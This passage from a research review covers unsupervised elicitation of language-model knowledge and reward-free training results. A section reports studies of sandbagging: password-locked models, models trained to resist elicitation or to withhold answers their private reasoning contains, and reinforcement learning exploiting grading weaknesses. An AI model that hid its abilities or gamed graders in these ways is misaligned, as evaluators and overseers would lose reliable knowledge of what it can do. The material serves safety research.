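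The reward model results show more directly where human labels help. Trained on 5,000 pairs of responses labeled by ICM, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.79 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69. Training on 5,000 human labels instead lowered Haiku's score slightly but raised Sonnet's. On two hard parts of the test, chat and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet reached 0.66 with human labels. Those labels either taught Sonnet something new or brought out an ability that ICM could not.

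### Simpler methods that recover most of the gain

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published experiments testing which parts of ICM account for its performance. They built methods from those parts that need less compute, and ran them on the same datasets with similar settings. They report each result as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and the score with golden labels. If the untrained model scores 50 and golden labels give 70, a method that scores 65 has recovered 75 percent of the gap.

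| Method | Recovered with examples in the prompt | Recovered with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the first method, the prompt shows two claims, one randomly chosen to be labeled True and the other labeled False. The model then judges a new claim. For fine-tuning, the model labels 512 training claims this way, trains on its own predictions, and then labels the next 512 with its updated parameters. The random labels appear only in the prompt.

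*Bootstrapping* replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions. The model first labels some claims without examples. Eight of these predictions go into a prompt for labelling further claims, and 128 of the new predictions go into the final prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried keeping only the most confident predictions, on the theory that ICM succeeds by labelling easy claims first. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference once they repeated the process.

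Logical consistency can make labels much more accurate because it turns two separate judgements into a ranking. Suppose a model gives a right solution a score of 2 and a wrong one a score of 1, where any score above zero means True. If it judges them separately, it labels both True and is right about only one. If only one can be True, the model picks the one with the higher score and labels both correctly. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on predictions that the researchers had corrected in this way nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels, with no examples in the prompt and no bootstrapping. But people had to specify that only one of the two solutions could be True, so the correction relies on some outside knowledge of the task.

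Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. In their tests, removing logical consistency made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always made the labels collapse to a single value. Shrivastava and colleagues' results show that ICM's search is unnecessary on these datasets. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping tends to increase it indirectly by choosing each label in light of others.

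### What random labels tell a model

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had already found that solved examples in a prompt improved performance considerably, and that replacing their labels with random ones lowered it only slightly. The drop was even smaller when the random labels occurred in the same proportions as the true ones.

Others soon found exceptions. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) concluded that how much correct labels matter depends on the set-up, particularly how wordy the prompt template is and how large the model is. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples that closely resembled the test question, and found that random labels then reduced performance significantly on almost every dataset. This makes sense if a model tends to copy the label of a near-identical example.

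A prompt with random labels might mark "563 + 247 − 189 = 621" as False and "412 + 358 − 176 = 604" as True. Both labels are wrong, but the prompt still shows the output format, in which each claim is followed by either True or False and the two are about equally common. The examples also make it clearer that the task is to judge whether arithmetic is correct, and so which of its abilities the model should use. They don't help the model work out whether a new sum is right, so any accuracy above chance on new sums has to come from what it already knew.

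Shrivastava and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words, so the model could not lose a point by writing its answer in the wrong place. The format gain here therefore differs from the one in Anna's question, where the extractor missed an answer outside the box. However, the comparison may mean little if the model gives some other word a much higher probability than either of the two.

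They found that a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts encouraged that. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so text that ends in a separate space is rare in their training data, except before numbers. The model continues "The capital of France is" with Paris, but if a space is added at the end, it continues with a distance in kilometres. When the researchers removed the space, accuracy without examples rose slightly, and accuracy with randomly labelled examples rose more. The space may have lowered some of the original scores, including ICM's, so the comparison with the newer methods is not entirely fair to ICM.

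Fixing the prompt helped only slightly when there were no examples, so the faulty prompt cannot explain most of the benefit of random labels. The remaining benefit could come from conveying the format or from identifying the task, and these experiments don't separate the two. Giving the model True and False verdicts on an unrelated subject could separate them, because it would convey the format but not the task.

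On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of what golden examples achieved, so knowing the right labels added almost nothing. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels reached its maximum of about 61 percent with four examples, while accuracy with golden labels kept rising up to 16 examples, where it reached about 68 percent. Random labels improved on the untrained model by about 10 points, so roughly 10 of the 17 points gained with golden labels required no information about which solutions were right.

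The other seven points depend on labels that track correctness, but people don't have to supply those labels. After two rounds of bootstrapping, the model's own predictions closed much of the gap. This is better evidence of latent knowledge than the first ten points, because the missing information came from the model's judgments of which solutions were right. Part of the gap may also reflect a different standard of correctness, since Wen and colleagues' golden labels required valid intermediate steps as well as the right final answer.

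On the gender task, accuracy was significantly lower with random labels than with no examples, while one round of bootstrapping was enough to match the accuracy with golden examples.

### A leak and a failed replication

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because the consistency rule reveals something about the answers. In a summary of their work, Wen and colleagues say the rule forbids two different answers to the same question from both being correct. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use required answers with the same golden label to receive the same predicted label, and answers with opposite golden labels to receive opposite ones.

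One question asks for the largest European city that does not host a national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four share one golden label. A model may not reliably label Saint Petersburg, but it can surely label London as wrong, because London hosts a government. The rule then requires the same label for Saint Petersburg. ICM's 90.9 percent on this task is therefore not a fully unsupervised result, and neither are the newer methods' scores where they use the same rule.

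Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM itself with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the program had labelled all 256 claims. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other groups reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would not be fair, because finding it requires golden labels.

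This doesn't show that the original results are wrong. Wen and colleagues had found them suspiciously good, so they removed the golden labels from the data files and repeated the runs. One member of the team also reproduced the findings on a different model with separately written code. But the published program is evidently fragile, and it is slow. The model must score all the labels so far at every step, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four large processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

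### When more golden labels are available

All of these comparisons used about 2,000 training claims. GSM8K and Alpaca contain more than ten times as many, and Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000, though nobody ran ICM at this size. With golden labels, accuracy was roughly ten points higher than with 2,000 claims. With the model's own labels, it mostly did not improve, and in some runs it collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, as it had for Shafayat and colleagues, but the larger dataset still gave little or no benefit.

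Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs taught the model something new, which elicitation cannot do by definition. That is plausible, but the ten points alone don't establish it, because a latent ability can also keep improving with more data, as Donoway and colleagues point out. Either way, a method that matches golden labels at 2,000 examples may not have reached the best performance golden labels can give.

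The datasets were also favourable because True and False were about equally common, every claim had a definite answer, and no other pattern in the data stood out more than correctness.

### Voting on the test questions themselves

In ICM, the model judges answers it is given, whereas in test-time reinforcement learning it generates its own answers and is trained on the majority vote. *TTRL* applied this method to test questions without using the answer key. For each question, it used 64 of the model's attempts for the vote and 32 of those for training. It then scored the model on the same questions.

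| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

These are average scores for a single attempt. Gains are large on the first three tests, which cover competition mathematics. On the fourth, which covers graduate-level science, gains are small and the first model got slightly worse. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise to 40.2 percent is about eight more problems solved.

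Qwen2.5 models made most of the largest gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* observes that striking results from training with little or no supervision come mainly from this family on these three mathematics tests, and attributes this to contamination. The Llama model's gain of 15 points on MATH-500 suggests that the method does more than exploit contamination, though that gain is less than half the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's.

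The rewards were more accurate than the labels. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for only 37 percent of the problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so even when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly earned no reward. The developers call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works on hard problems. The explanation is incomplete, because when a label is wrong, every attempt that earns a reward is also wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that the votes alone are generally not enough to identify the wrong labels, since a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a right one.

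### Whether training passes the starting model's vote

*TTRL* reports that training can make a model more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. Merely matching that vote would only reduce the compute needed to get its answers. After training on AMC, the average single attempt of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored over 20 points higher than the starting model's vote over 16 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its starting vote on MATH-500 and on every other test where the developers made the comparison.

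Shafayat and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found a much smaller improvement. They compared votes over 32 attempts before and after training. The gain was noticeable but limited, and it was larger on tests with more questions. This fits the evidence from Wilson and colleagues that training on some questions corrects answers to others, since a larger test offers more opportunities for such corrections.

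The starting scores in *TTRL* may explain part of the disagreement. *TTRL* divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems but 36.3 percent of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2 percent. The untrained model was probably losing points on the easiest problems for something other than mathematics, such as reaching the limit before it stated an answer.

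Such failures can weaken a vote as well as a single attempt. Shafayat and colleagues count only attempts that contain a readable answer. The published outline of *TTRL*'s voting program has no step that removes attempts without one. If the program treats a missing answer as an answer, "no answer" could win the vote on some questions. The starting model's voting score would then understate what the model could do, and training could exceed that score just by teaching the model to finish its attempts.

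*TTRL* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the correct answers to MATH-500, its accuracy rose along almost the same curve as when it was trained on voted answers. The paper treats this as evidence that the voted answers are good labels. But correct answers added so little over voted ones that this result, too, suggests much of the gain doesn't depend on learning which answers are right.

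He and colleagues, who include several of *TTRL*'s developers, assume in their proof about sharpening that the majority answer to a question never changes. If so, a model trained on a single question cannot do better on it than its own majority vote. They tested this assumption by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, though they rewarded confident text instead of using a vote. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of its answer.

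The same two problems also changed from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained the model on other problems. They used six, one at a time, chosen because the model's highest-reward attempts at them were mostly wrong. The training plausibly made the model settle on answers in which it was already more confident, since wrong answers to unrelated problems can hardly have taught it how to solve these two.

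## Experiments with misleading patterns and deliberately hidden abilities

Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the model had no initial leaning towards the right answers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems where only one contained the word "sun", and they counted that poem as the better one. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to judge which poem in each pair was better. Internal Coherence Maximization, their search for labels that predict one another, did no better than guessing.

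A model of this size can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but it didn't know the researchers' taste and couldn't learn it from the poems. One sentence of explanation would probably have been enough. An elicitation method can therefore fail completely on a task the model is able to do.

Wen and colleagues describe such a preference as not *salient*, meaning that it does not stand out to the model among the many ways of sorting the poems. A different problem arises when the wrong pattern stands out. The method then returns confident, consistent labels that follow that pattern instead of the intended one.

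### Consistent answers to the wrong question

The first clear evidence of this problem came from work on contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, instead of its written answers. Each question becomes two statements. For "Is 563 + 247 − 189 equal to 621?", one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A *probe*, which is a small formula applied to the activations, gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

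[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word.

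Across five models and ten datasets with balanced labels, the probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after a correction for their tendency to favour one reply, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7 percent. When a misleading prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, the probe's accuracy did not fall.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero on this loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, instead of truth. Such a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof does not show that training would find this probe, or that such a simple formula could express it.

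Their experiments show that training does find wrong patterns. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a third, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting values, but nearly half gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while the rest gave the right one.

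Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the second experiment may only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement, rather than represent her beliefs. But they expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Patterns more salient than truth

Wen and colleagues presented mutual predictability as an answer to this criticism. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods of this kind still work on less favourable data. They tested bootstrapped prompting, which had performed about as well as Internal Coherence Maximization in the experiments of Shrivastava and colleagues. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization itself or any method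 that fine-tunes the model.

| Method | How it judges a claim | Source of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | Compares the model's probabilities for two words, such as True and False | none |
| Random examples | The same, after examples with random labels | none |
| Bootstrapped examples | The same, after examples the model labelled over several rounds | none |
| Random probe | Uses a random direction in the activations | none |
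| Contrast-consistent search | Uses a probe trained with the loss above | none |
| Principal component | Uses the direction in which the paired statements' differences vary most | none |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a probe trained on number comparisons | easy task |
| Combined probe | Trains on the contrast-consistent loss and the easy task together | easy task |
| Ensembles | Combine 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | none or easy task |

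For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also ran prompts and probes with correct labels from the task itself. Training an unsupervised probe does not determine which end of its scale means "true", so they used correct labels there too, choosing the end that fitted them better.

The first test used grade-school word problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and Llama 3.1 8B had to judge which was more correct. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of one randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation and question marks to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

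However, part of the drop may be reasonable deference to the professor rather than distraction. Professors are usually right about grade-school mathematics, and the model had no information showing that this one was right only half the time.

The other tests of salience used text with two real patterns. One set consisted of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and all but the ensembles of principal components still did so when it asked whether the statement was factually correct.

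An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many political claims are true, which would leave political leaning as the easiest pattern to find. This explanation is less plausible for the second set, comments from news sites, because recognising a sexually explicit comment takes no specialised knowledge. Yet when the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Clear wording is often the only way to specify a task without labels, and it was not enough for these methods.

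### Unbalanced sets and questions without an answer

The second challenge is that real data is rarely half true and half false. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

Contrast-consistent search and the principal component could be expected to perform worse when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. If every solution is correct, for example, every statement ending in "True" is true and every statement ending in "False" is false, so subtracting the average for each ending should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. Both methods did perform significantly worse when all the solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, to the researchers' surprise, both did as well as with balanced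 data or better. Perhaps wrong solutions differ more in how wrong they look, so some of the variation related to truth survives the subtraction. A good solver produces mostly correct solutions, so data from a model's own attempts is likely to be unbalanced in the way that hurts these methods.

For the third challenge, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and opinions scores in between. They measured this as

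relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*),

where *G* is the set of scores on mathematics and *X* is an equal mixture of the scores on mathematics and on politics. Suppose correct solutions score 2, incorrect ones −2 and all opinions 0. The relative confidence is then 1, the ideal. If the opinions also split evenly between 2 and −2, it is 0.5.

With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80 percent of the time, but every method's relative confidence was below 0.6. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026), a shorter account, explains two of the failures. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. Some unsupervised methods instead learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the researchers attribute partly to how different the two kinds of text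 are. In either case, keeping only the most confident labels would not reliably remove questions with no correct answer.

The two hopes in the paper's title are ensembles and easy tasks with known answers. If the most salient pattern is wrong, the right one may be among the next few, and an ensemble might pick it up. Easy labelled tasks might help identify which pattern is truth. In practice, the ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning in the political statements but not toxicity in the comments. The easy-to-hard probe's one dependable advantage is that an unbalanced training set cannot affect it, because it never trains on that set. Salient patterns still misled it, and it was overconfident about opinions. No method did well on all three challenges. Users need these methods most where they have no correct labels to check against, so they would also struggle to notice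 failures, which Canavan and colleagues call "silent".

### Abilities behind a password

In those tests, the data made the right answer hard to find. Other researchers have instead trained a model to perform below its ability, a behavior usually called *sandbagging*. Because these researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovers.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a model has an ability, then test whether elicitation methods can bring it out without the password.

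On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of a subject usually recovered hidden performance in the others too, sometimes even when each area had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model, many of them wrong, raised performance above the weaker model's level but not to the full hidden level.

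The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where even the weak behaviour sometimes produced correct programs. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model being imitated was so poor that there was little to reward. When the locked model wrote random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Huang and colleagues' theory of coverage predicts that results will depend in this way on how often the model already produces good answers.

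These models may have been unusually easy to unlock because Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of them to do the task well. That training probably made the hidden behaviour more salient than it would be in a model that developed it by accident. On a small artificial task, models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given it later.

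### Later tests of underperforming models

Fine-tuning on a few correct answers was still the most widely used elicitation method in late 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead set a few of a model's activations to the values they take when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

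*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether an evaluator can tell models that deliberately underperform from ordinary ones. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. New prompts misled the team because they improved some ordinary models more than one of the underperforming models.

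Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task recovered the full performance of both underperforming models on that task, but it also raised the scores of ordinary models, one of which gained 10 points on a science test. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 percent after fine-tuning on one winning game. Their opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves from that game. The single demonstration had therefore taught the models something new.

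The size of a gain can also mislead. One underperforming model improved by 36 points after training on a demonstration of a tool-use task, but giving it the password improved it by only 13. Most of the 36-point gain therefore did not come from removing the deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such errors would occur because the main game had only two underperforming models, both built on the same Llama model.

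Two studies show how elicitation can fail even when a model has the ability being tested. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. These models resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning but still did well on related tasks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold its findings on code-checking problems that a weaker model would miss. The original model solved 71 percent of the difficult test problems. The trained model reported none of these answers under any of the prompts tried, and at most 8 percent after any one of three short rounds of further training. Yet its private reasoning contained the right answer about as often as the original model's did.

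The further training also lowered the original model's score to between 24 and 32 percent, so there was less ability to recover than the 71 percent suggests. Answers were much easier to elicit from a password-locked model built from the same original, which gave 39 percent of them after repeated prompting and 61 percent after two training steps on a weaker model's responses. The resistant model eventually solved 40 percent, after eight times as much ordinary chat training as the standard test used. An evaluator who stopped at the standard amount and could not read the model's reasoning would have had little reason to suspect that it had the ability.

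A successful elicitation therefore puts a lower bound on what a model can do. This bound also applies to the starting model, unless the elicitation taught the ability, as it did in noughts and crosses. A failure doesn't show that the ability is absent because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, an untried prompt might still bring it out. Repeated failure with strong methods is some evidence of absence, and it is stronger evidence if the same methods have worked on models with equally well-hidden abilities.

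### When the same model writes and grades the tasks

None of these studies had an underperforming model write and grade its own training tasks, and Canavan and colleagues exclude models that interfere on purpose from their scope. But the reward rules of self-play suggest that the proposer would be steered away from problems on which the model hides its ability. Suppose a model can calculate 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 correctly, but its developers have trained it to drop the decimals, so it answers 235 in all four attempts. Under Chen and colleagues' voting rule, the four attempts agree, so the problem counts as too easy and the proposer gets no reward. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, Python marks all four attempts wrong, so the problem counts as too hard and the proposer again gets no reward.

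If the model gave the right answer in one attempt out of four, rewards from Python could gradually elicit the ability, while a vote among its answers would reinforce the underperformance. Coherence between answers would not necessarily help, because a model that consistently imitates a weaker one can produce labels that predict one another well.

The choice of tasks also matters. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, the model that underperformed on many tasks improved on most of them after a demonstration of just one, but the model that underperformed on a single task improved on it only when the demonstration came from that task. A self-written curriculum that didn't include this task would leave the ability hidden, even if all its answer keys were correct.

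A separate grader may help even if it is weaker than the model it grades. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used weaker models to supervise models trained to underperform in mathematics, science and programming. They first fine-tuned the underperforming models on the supervisor's answers, then applied reinforcement learning. This recovered 88 to 99 percent of full performance, even with a supervisor of only 8 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The fine-tuning disrupted the pattern of wrong answers, so the models produced correct answers that reinforcement learning could then reward.

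Neither step was reliable alone, according to the abstract as published by MATS, a research fellowship programme. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning almost always led the model to exploit weaknesses in the grading, and fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker. Ordinary self-play has no equivalent of the fine-tuning step, because the underperforming model produces every answer.

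The method also required that the model could not tell training from real use, because otherwise it could do well in training and underperform again afterwards. A model that writes its own training problems might recognise them more easily than problems written by others, though nobody in these studies tested this. One precaution is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct answers from an outside source and compare it with the self-trained version on questions written by people. If the copy scores much higher, self-training may have left some ability hidden, although the outside answers could also have taught the copy something new.

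## Training with rewards that say nothing about correctness

Random rewards, unlike correct answers supplied from outside, cannot teach a model which answers are right. If reinforcement learning with random rewards still improves the model, the improvement must come from what the model already contained, the wording of the training questions, or a change in how it writes its answers.

### Five rewards for one model

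In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with each of five rewards for 300 steps. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
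| Wrong answer | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format only | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

On this model, training on votes beat training on coin tosses by 5.7 points, and training on true answers added another 2.0. Reporting just the 27.1-point gain would make the votes look almost five times as useful as the comparison with coin tosses suggests.

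Only the coin toss ignores the response completely. The wrong-answer reward still requires somebody to know which answers are wrong, and an attempt earns it only if it ends in a readable answer that the model was already fairly likely to give. Rewarding 0.1, 30 or 70 percent of attempts at random gave similar gains at different speeds. Rewarding none left the model unchanged, because training depends on differences between rewards.

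Gains were smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, true rewards were clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The contest has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra problem solved.

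Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every non-random reward. The OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards, and the Llama models improved little or got worse with uninformative rewards. *TTRL*'s voting method also often failed to help models outside the Qwen family.

To explain the difference, the researchers looked at how the Qwen model solves problems. Before training, about 65 percent of its responses contained Python code, which it could not run. Those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for responses without code. After training, even with random rewards, more than 90 percent of its responses contained code. Prompts that encouraged code also raised the score.

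But the extra code explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, increasing the share of responses with code from 65 to 90 percent would have added about eight points, and increasing it to 100 percent would have added less than twelve. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so the responses must also have improved in some other way.

### A reward for confidence, with a format control

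Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested a reward that needs no answer key but does depend on the response. Their method, RENT, rewards the model for writing text it is sure of:

R(*y*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(*v*) log pₜ(*v*),

where *T* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the response *y*, and pₜ(*v*) is the probability that the model gave to token *v* at step *t*. The reward is 0 if the model was certain at every step, and about −0.69 if every step was an even choice between two tokens.

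The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA. For every test except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions without the answers. They also trained each model with a format-only reward. The table gives average scores over the five tests, in percent.

| Model | Before | Format only | RENT | Share of RENT's gain from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
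| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 36.3 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 53.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 65% |

Overall, the format-only reward recovered about half of RENT's gain. It beat RENT in five of the 30 combinations of model and test (three on GSM8K, one on AIME and one on GPQA), always by less than a point. Prabhudesai and colleagues explain that a test can be so easy that a model has only the format left to learn, or so hard that neither reward helps. This explanation fits all five cases. The largest gain from format-only training was on GPQA, where it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 22.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, to 34.0 percent. RENT raised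 the same model to 40.0 percent.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards. Its score on each of the five tests was within half a point of the format-only score, and both averages were 52.8. Random rewards therefore helped this model no more than format rewards did, whereas confidence rewards added about five points beyond either.

### Remembered problems and an unfamiliar template

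The Qwen models may have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* cut problems short and let models continue the text. Given the start of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the problem, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it correctly.

Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6 percent of the time and gave the right answer 53.6 percent of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't show that this contamination caused the gains.

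To test that, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. The answers often have many decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. They used a graded one instead:

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

where *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 621.5 instead of 621 earns about 0.75, and 631 earns about 0.49.

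True rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which the paper attributes to format, but the gains faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

The paper concludes that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Long decimal arithmetic offers few chances to choose a better method, and writing Python without running it is unlikely to help much.

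The paper also contains evidence for a simpler explanation, that most of the apparent gain may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Chat models receive each question in a *chat template*, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models have not been trained on dialogue in this template, and using it considerably lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the trained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the accuracies in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

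The two explanations are compatible. Contamination could explain why the model had the answers, and the template could explain why it did not give them at first. But a model that works out its answers could also recover from a bad prompt, so the recovery itself is not evidence of memorisation.

### A search for the memorised answers

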